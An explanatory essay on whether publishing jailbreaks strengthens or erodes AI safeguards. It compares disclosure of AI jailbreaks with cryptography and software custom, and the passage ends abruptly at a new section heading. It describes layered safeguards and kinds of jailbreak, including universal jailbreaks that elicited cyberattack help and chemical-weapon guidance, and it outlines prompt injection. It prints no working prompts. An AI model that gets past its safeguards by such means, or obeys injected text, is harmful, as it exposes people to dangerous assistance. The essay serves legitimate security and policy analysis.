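# Does publishing attacks on AI safeguards strengthen or erode them?

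## What does publishing a jailbreak reveal, and to whom?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build safeguards around subjects like cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Company staff, academics and hobbyists attack these safeguards to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and they often succeed. Publishing a jailbreak can warn other researchers and press the company to act, but it can also give a working technique to people who want to misuse the model.

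The dilemma is older than AI. Cryptographers routinely publish attacks on their own ciphers, and researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually publish them after warning the maker. Many AI researchers cite these customs as a reason to publish jailbreaks. Whether the customs apply to AI depends partly on how AI safeguards work and partly on what a publication contains and who reads it.

### Safeguards and the jailbreaks that pass them

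Most people use the leading models over the internet, on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. This lets the developer place several safeguards between a request and an answer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during the conversation and block those they classify as harmful. In monitoring, the developer later searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and can ban the accounts behind them. Access limits restrict who may use a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that combines these safeguards. In June 2026 the company released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence.

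Developers layer safeguards because they do not expect any single one to hold. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to produce, and it kept customer data for 30 days so that staff could study those that succeeded.

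The announcement of a jailbreak may reveal less than it appears to, because a prompt that defeats refusal training can still fail against a classifier. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak and stressed the strength of its classifiers.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who test safeguards, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure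 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models. One recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

How severe people judge a jailbreak to be can matter a good deal. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The US government learned of it and on 12 June placed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone until 1 July. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor, saying that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a motive to understate severity, and the industry had no shared scale that could settle the question.

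In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four components. Capability gain, or uplift, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already had. Breadth counts the different tasks on which it works, and ease of weaponization measures how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The fourth component is discoverability, on which a technique that is already public gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its score, unless it offers no uplift, in which case it stays in the lowest band however widely it circulates.

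### Content, timing and audience

Publishing a jailbreak involves several decisions, starting with how much to reveal. Finders can announce only that a weakness exists, name its general kind, describe the method, print working prompts, or release code that runs the attack automatically. Each further step helps more readers, both defenders and attackers. Announcing that a weakness exists warns customers and officials without helping anyone repeat the attack, while a working prompt can be useful to someone with no skill.

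Recent papers differ in how much they disclose. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a new class of attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) but left out significant details and released no attack prompts or code. *ADVERSA* (2026) names only general categories of successful attack and offers researchers fuller material on request. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further, providing a method and prompt templates with the harmful content removed. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces the text of a jailbreak whose creator had already taken public credit for it, on the grounds that the analysis required the wording. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a jailbreak benchmark, withholds the specific attacks it uses so as not to help malicious users.

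The finder also chooses when to publish. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes enough detail for others to reproduce the weakness, without waiting for a repair. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a repair or an agreed period, called an embargo. The UK researchers gave the two companies whose systems they had attacked at least six weeks' notice before publication. Both companies reproduced the attack and began work on defences. OpenAI likewise received the complete technical details of *Involuntary In-Context Learning* before publication. No company received advance notice of *ADVERSA*, because the weakness belonged to a class that researchers had already documented.

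Researchers must also choose whom to tell, and their practices vary. Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral candidate who led a 2025 proposal on flaw reporting, called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some people post their methods on the social network X. Others tell only one company about a technique that may affect many, and some keep quiet for fear of a ban. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Sharing a technique only through that channel can help several large developers but leave academics and smaller companies unaware of it. Telling a government is not a neutral act either,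 as the Fable 5 episode showed.

The word "strengthen" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the safeguards on a model in use today or to those that developers will build for later models. A public jailbreak can leave the current model exposed for weeks and still teach designers something that improves its successor. A private repair can close the gap in one product while other developers go on making the same mistake. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* cites both kinds of benefit. The companies were already working on defences for their current systems, and the researchers thought that defenders elsewhere, including those who do not deal with jailbreaks, should know about this class of attack.

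### Open publication, restraint and coordination

Supporters of open publication argue that secrecy protects very little, because attackers already know the techniques or could easily learn them. *Blind Compliance* makes this argument about jailbreaks that circulate freely among enthusiasts but that few outsiders have studied, and concludes that publishing them should help security researchers more than attackers. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* rejects concealment as "security through obscurity", the term for a defence that works only while nobody understands it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, summarise the wider case that obscurity is hard to maintain, creates false confidence and conflicts with scientific openness. After researchers developed attacks on freely available models that also worked on closed ones, the security writer Bruce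 Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, feared that people would treat this as a reason to oppose open models. He called that "a terrible argument", because developers learn how to harden closed systems by studying open ones.

Others favour restraint, mainly because they doubt that publication leads to repairs as reliably in AI as in software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, concluded that openness probably benefits security less in AI than in computer security, and that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. Some developers share the doubt about repairs without drawing the same conclusion. Anthropic remarks that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and Google has attributed its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks to the long-term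 work that fixes require. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A related argument concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent through text that the agent reads. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that successful injections demonstrate a design trade-off rather than individual repairable bugs, and that calling them "fixed" misleads defenders, since another successful prompt often turns up the same day. The post gives little support to secrecy, because it also says that defenders deserve to know how much risk a vendor's design carries.

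Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a jailbreak before telling the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post on social media, because malicious users could extract dangerous information before the developer fixes it. They also object to some companies' demands for permanent confidentiality, and want a limited embargo followed by publication. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that developers set up dedicated reporting programmes and refrain from legal action against researchers who use them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes a larger role for the government, in which federal agencies would receive reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. These proposals agree on the order of disclosure but differ over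 who decides when an embargo ends.

AI researchers were slow to adopt the custom. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024, and found none that declared coordinated disclosure. About half contained no discussion of ethics. But many of the papers covered attacks on older models or models that the researchers had trained themselves, where reporting to a vendor would have been less useful. The survey also found that 36% of the papers came without usable code, so defenders had to rebuild the attacks before they could test their own systems. Researchers did notify developers about the attacks in several of the 2026 papers described above, so practice has changed among at least some researchers.

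### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about attackers, defenders and repairs, and Shevlane and Dafoe tried to identify which ones matter. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the staged release borrowed their arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher of Salesforce likewise compared open release to the practice of security researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that such arguments hold only in some fields. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, not the other benefits of open science.

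The first factor is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers or defenders would have had the knowledge without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover a technique themselves or learn it from one another, the less a paper helps them. Similarly, a developer whose own red team has already found a jailbreak learns nothing from reading about it. *Blind Compliance* relies on this factor when it points to techniques that jailbreakers already share.

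Shevlane and Dafoe rule out one version of the argument, that publishing is justified because another team will soon publish the same result or because earlier papers already contain most of it. Everyone in a field can reason this way at once. In their view, researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. *ADVERSA* justifies naming general categories of attack by their presence in the literature, which is a weak reason by this standard, but its decision to withhold exact prompts fits the standard well.

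The next factor is the ability to apply the knowledge. Attackers must notice the publication, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires, such as money, equipment or further expertise. Knowledge useful to one side can also help the other, as when the design of a detector helps an attacker evade it. An attack can be hard to discover but easy to carry out, and publishing it is then more dangerous because more readers can use it. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* misses this point when it argues for publication on the grounds that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack, so concealment achieves little.

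Publishing a technique most helps attackers of intermediate ability, because the most capable would have found it anyway and the least capable cannot use it even with instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle group, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it, the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the finder releases. A deep scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who fell just short of it, while code helps the less skilled, since experts could write their own from the paper. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the group extends upward to nearly everyone else with the skill to use it. Ready-made attack code extends it downward to beginners. A universal jailbreak that a specialist spent months finding, then published as a prompt for others to copy, would extend it in both directions.

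Under the framework, how much publication helps defenders depends on how many more people will work on a solution afterwards, and above all on whether an effective repair is available. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or it may lie in the fundamentals of the system. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough to defend against it, but some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any response. In software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes the flaw. Repair is harder in other fields. For example, research that explains how to make a virus does little for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine against it.

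The last factor is how easily a repair can reach everyone affected. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. A website's owner, by contrast, can protect every visitor with one change. A model on its developer's servers resembles the website, since a new classifier applies to every user at once. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is closer to the locks because its developer cannot recall or repair the copies.

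These distinctions affect how far the 2020 conclusions apply to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general and worried mainly that AI would exploit social habits that nobody can patch. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people trust a familiar voice. A jailbreak exploits a digital system that the developer controls, so that part of their pessimism does not apply to hosted models. Their question about whether a weakness is fundamental applies much better, since developers themselves expect people to keep finding jailbreaks.

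### A worked example

Let r be the number of harmful uses per day by attackers who already know a jailbreak, and let a be the number per day that publication adds. Let Ts be the number of days until repair if the finder keeps the jailbreak secret, and Tp the number if the finder publishes it. The total number of harmful uses before repair is then r × Ts under secrecy and (r + a) × Tp under publication.

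Suppose that r is 2, a is 18 and Ts is 90. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented for illustration.

| What the finder does | Harmful uses per day | Days until repair | Total harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Publishes, and the developer repairs quickly | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Publishes, and the developer repairs slowly | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Reports privately, and the developer repairs quickly | 2 | 10 | 20 |
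| Reports privately, and the developer ignores the report | 2 | 90 | 180 |

Publication multiplies daily misuse by ten in this example, so it leads to less total misuse than secrecy only if it makes the repair more than ten times faster. The repair must take less than Ts × r ÷ (r + a), which here is nine days. Five days would be fast enough, but 60 would be far too slow. The result depends heavily on how many attackers already knew the jailbreak, and supporters of open publication assume that most did. In that case, with r at 18 and a at 2, the threshold would rise to 81 days, and publication would lead to less misuse even with a fairly slow repair.

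A private report that leads to a repair in ten days does better than secrecy or publication, because the developer learns of the weakness and new attackers do not. That advantage disappears if the developer ignores the report, which results in 180 harmful uses, compared with 100 for publication with a prompt repair. Developers do ignore some reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a report of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

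The calculation treats every harmful use as equally serious and holds r constant, although under secrecy more attackers may find the technique over time. It also ends on the day of the repair. It leaves out any help a published jailbreak gives developers in building better safeguards for their next models, and any harm to other companies if secrecy keeps them from learning that their own models share the weakness.

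## Why do cryptographers publish attacks on their own systems?

In the worked example, people already rely on the broken system. Cryptographers try to avoid that situation by attacking designs before anyone depends on them. If nobody uses a cipher, a published attack on it adds no harmful uses per day, however long the repair takes. Cryptographers took about a century to establish this custom, and governments sometimes opposed it. The custom works less well once a weak cipher is in wide use.

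### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher scrambles a message using a procedure, called the algorithm, and a secret number, called the key. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that an army could lose it to the enemy without harm. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle: a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

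The reasons are mostly practical. Millions of devices may contain the same algorithm, and anyone who buys one can take it apart. If a product depends on keeping its algorithm secret, a leak removes every customer's protection at once and the maker has to replace the product. A key is short and belongs to a few people, so a leak exposes only their messages, and they can replace the key in seconds.

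Publishing the algorithm gives an attacker little help when the key is long enough. A key of n binary digits, or bits, has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tested a trillion keys per second would need around 10^19 years to try them all.

But an algorithm may contain a shortcut that makes the full search unnecessary. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no such shortcut. People trust these ciphers because skilled people have failed to find one, and that failure is evidence only if they had the full design and would have announced a success. Kerckhoffs's principle explains why designers can safely publish a cipher, and other people publish attacks on it because trust in the cipher depends on this evidence.

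Cryptographers even publish attacks that don't break any system in use. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds when it has a 128-bit key, and researchers regularly report attacks on versions with fewer rounds. Attackers can't use these results against the full cipher, but other readers learn how much safety margin it has left.

### DES and the right to publish

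Academics in the United States won the freedom to publish in a long dispute with their government, much of it over the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM supplied one, and the bureau adopted it in 1977 after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The bureau published the full algorithm, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasoning behind it secret. The key had only 56 bits, and no outsider could explain the choice of the S-boxes, the cipher's central lookup tables. Some academics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

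Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every possible key for the Data Encryption Standard in about a day. A Senate committee reported the next year that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design.

The explanation for the S-boxes came much later. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of related messages and deduces the key from how the differences between them spread. The technique defeated several ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT had published in 1987, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in a 1994 article in IBM's research journal that the IBM team had known of the technique by 1974 and had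 built the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept this secret because explaining the design would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers and reduced the American lead in the field.

Both sides of the argument about publication can use this history. IBM and the NSA used what they knew privately to make DES stronger, and their silence preserved an advantage for American codebreakers for about sixteen years. During those years, designers elsewhere built ciphers with a weakness nobody had told them about. The public critics of DES were wrong about the S-boxes but right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

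Meanwhile, academics were fighting for permission to publish. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers on cryptography might violate arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman but were less sure about his students, so he presented their work himself at a conference that October. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida of the University of Wisconsin had invented, then withdrew the order within months after protests.

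Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, while remaining free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Voluntary review could not stop anyone determined to release a paper. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

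By then academic cryptographers had an annual conference and a professional association, and they could make a career by breaking one another's ciphers. The government kept restricting exports of encryption software through the 1990s and relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

### Open competitions

When NIST needed a successor to DES, it ran a public contest. It called for candidates in 1997 and accepted fifteen designs the following year. Each team had a motive to publish attacks, since breaking a rival's design eliminated it. Audience members found flaws in Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became AES in November 2001. The public had more than three years to attack the candidates before anyone had to depend on them.

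NIST used the same approach for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over the internet and lets people sign documents digitally. Most public-key systems use either RSA, whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA urged a move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015 it told organisations that had not yet switched to keep their money and prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. There were no standards for these algorithms, so NIST began an open process to develop some. It accepted 69 complete submissions in 2017 and published the first three standards in 2024.

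Researchers broke several candidates during the selection process, some of them late. Rainbow, a scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in February 2022, when Ward Beullens of IBM Research published an attack on it. His attack could recover a secret key for the smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. NIST chose its winners a few months later and left Rainbow out.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, came closer to real use. NIST had just advanced it to a further round of study when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in July 2022. Their program used a theorem published in 1997 and recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, and Amazon offered it in a cloud service. All three combined it with an older elliptic-curve method, so an eavesdropper who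 broke SIKE would still have had to break that method too.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, another signature scheme, found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to roughly the square root of the original number of steps. The research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still under evaluation by NIST, and no production system used it. Its designers withdrew it the day after publication, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

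A quick withdrawal is possible only when others can check the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys. Anthropic's other result that day, a faster attack on a seven-round version of AES, was harder to verify. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also thought the timing was fortunate, because the world is replacing its public-key cryptography and a new ability to find weaknesses in public does the most good before the replacements are final.

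These cases show the custom at its best, but they also show that years without a serious break can be weak evidence of security. The idea behind SIKE had been public for eleven years and Rainbow for seventeen, and experts had studied both. The competition protected users because NIST delayed adoption and had other candidates based on different mathematics, so it could drop a broken scheme instead of repairing it.

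### Two broken hash functions

Publishing an attack on an algorithm does not remove it from use once people depend on it. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint, not the file. An attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. Cryptographers published warnings about both functions long before anyone demonstrated such a forgery.

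| Stage | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the algorithm | 1992 | 1995 |
| Early published weakness | 1993, with a more serious one in 1996 | 2005 |
| First published collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Demonstrated forgery | 2008 | 2020 |
| Official retirement | 2011, for digital signatures | End of 2030, for all US government uses |

The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's central component in 1996, a clear sign that developers should plan a replacement, but many did not. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced collisions in the full function in 2004, yet some companies that issue security certificates for websites still used MD5 in 2008.

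In December 2008 an international team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. They warned browser makers beforehand, gave the certificate an expiry date in the past, and initially held back details of their improved method. The company whose system they had exploited stopped using the MD5 hash function for new certificates within hours of the announcement, after twelve years of papers on increasingly serious weaknesses in MD5 had not led it to do so.

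Attackers did exploit MD5. In 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spyware that used a forged Microsoft certificate to pass as a Windows update. The forgery was possible because Microsoft still used MD5 in one of its certificate systems. It is hard to say how much published research helped Flame's makers. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who analysed the forgery, found that they had used an unpublished collision attack, so they had considerable expertise, although they could have built on earlier papers. MD5 also remained in use after its official retirement. In 2024, twenty years after Wang's collisions, researchers exploited MD5's weakness to attack RADIUS, a common protocol for logging in to networks.

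SHA-1's decline was better managed. Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced in 2005 that finding a collision would take far less work than its designers intended, though still too much for almost anyone to attempt. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, and in 2007 it opened a competition for a new hash function. The main browsers were already rejecting SHA-1 certificates, or about to, when researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first collision in February 2017. The researchers withheld their code for 90 days. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more flexible attack that could forge identities in PGP, an email encryption system. Early publication gave web companies twelve years to prepare, and most did, but many older systems still contain SHA-1.

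### MIFARE Classic, a secret cipher

Makers who kept their algorithms secret did no better. The Dutch company NXP sold enormous numbers of its MIFARE Classic contactless chip for transport tickets and door passes, including London's Oyster card. NXP never published the chip's cipher, Crypto1. The 48-bit key was already short when the chip appeared in 1994, and the design had other weaknesses that public reviewers had no chance to catch.

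In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered much of the cipher by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen then reconstructed the whole algorithm and found practical ways to copy cards. The university told the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP went to court to stop the paper, but a judge in Arnhem refused in July, reasoning that any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip and not from an article about it. The seven months between notice and publication gave operators time to add checks, but a software update could not replace the chips in cards already issued. London began issuing cards with a different chip about a year after the paper appeared.

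A similar attempt in Boston made the flaw more public. In August 2008 the transport authority obtained an order that stopped three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its ticketing system, which included MIFARE cards. Conference organisers had already distributed the slides, and the authority's court filings contained a confidential report the students had written for it. A judge lifted the order ten days later.

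Courts have not always sided with researchers. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block a paper on Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher used in car immobilisers. Two of the Radboud researchers were on the team that wrote it. The paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed. Owners went two years without a full account of the weakness, and many affected cars were still on the road after the paper appeared.

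### AI finds weaknesses in cryptography already in use

In late 2026, AI companies faced the choice that competitions are supposed to prevent. Anthropic treated its two sets of findings very differently.

Anthropic published the less dangerous set of results on 30 November. The papers concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, who published an assessment the same day as the papers. The main result is a quantum-computer attack on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. Other findings supported the security of unstructured lattices.

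CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why such a striking result has so little immediate effect. Let n be the size of each structured component and k the number of components. For a fixed k, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. Against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes it impractical and vastly slower than the best earlier attacks.

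The panel nevertheless expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to build systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. It also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, since a capable model's failures are useful evidence about a cipher. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

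The other findings affect cryptography in use now, and the companies kept them private. On 2 December US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

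The companies had good reasons for caution. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no patch can fix the affected algorithms, and users have to replace them. Makers of ordinary software often ask for an embargo of about 90 days, but replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A published method could give attackers everything they needed long before most organisations had switched to different algorithms.

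Keeping the method secret did not hide the target. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared the NSA's new guidance with its earlier recommendations. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), on the day of the warning, that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion about some curves and added that the continued approval of RSA suggested no progress on factoring. Any warning specific enough to help defenders choose a replacement also shows attackers where to look.

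A vaguer warning can cause harm too. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that officials named no affected algorithms, that academic cryptographers had mostly stayed quiet, and that those who knew the details had, as he understood it, sworn secrecy. Everyone else had to rely on conflicting rumours. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one common curve was "broken" in the cryptographer's sense, while VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Soghoian feared a rushed and expensive upgrade that might take important systems offline. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than a fifth of its value.

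The NSA reportedly went further than asking for secrecy. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. Anthropic released its lattice papers during the reported pause, so any pause evidently still allowed some earlier work to be published. Reuters also described proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work and to give the NSA a first look at significant discoveries, but could not determine whether these would become formal rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies handle such research.

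Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens a system in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing the research, since adversaries can make the same discoveries and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, but many cryptographers without one would say the same. The history of DES supports her argument against slowing research, because academics in another country independently rediscovered differential cryptanalysis after IBM found it in the 1970s.

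That history is also why some cryptographers distrust the NSA to judge what to release. In the 1970s the agency kept a technique secret partly because it was useful against foreign ciphers. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, or if a foreign agency does, secrecy protects the public less than it seems to, because capable attackers already know about them. If nobody else has found them, secrecy delays attackers, though probably not for long if other countries' models are only months behind.

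The cryptographers' custom is therefore a clear guide for a candidate such as HAWK, but much less so for a cipher in daily use. Under the custom, researchers should attack the deployed cipher and warn its users, but it does not settle when to release the method. Even waiting until everyone has moved to new algorithms would leave some people exposed, because replacing the cipher protects only the messages sent afterwards. Intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades later, and the NSA has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

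## What has publishing flaws done for ordinary software?

Ordinary software is easier to fix than a broken cipher, because its makers can usually send customers a patch over the internet. Software also provides the best evidence on the effects of publishing flaws, because companies keep dated records of flaws, patches and attacks, and researchers have analysed them for more than two decades.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

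In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that spread through much of the early internet by exploiting flaws in common software. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where people could report such flaws. CERT passed reports to software makers in confidence and usually published nothing until a patch was ready. Makers had little reason to hurry, and some flaws went unfixed for months or years.

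Frustrated researchers began to publish flaws themselves, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Stewart and Cross (2013) summarise the argument that followed. Supporters of full disclosure held that administrators could protect their systems only if they knew exactly what was wrong. They also argued that software makers could dismiss a private report as hypothetical but had to answer a public one. Opponents replied that the same details helped attackers, so researchers should wait for a patch before publishing.

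Deadlines gave each side part of what it wanted. In October 2000 CERT adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had produced a patch. Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. A maker gets only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

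Many companies now also run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws privately. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that security researchers widely regard both parts of coordinated disclosure, the private warning and the later publication, as best practice.

### Publication and patches

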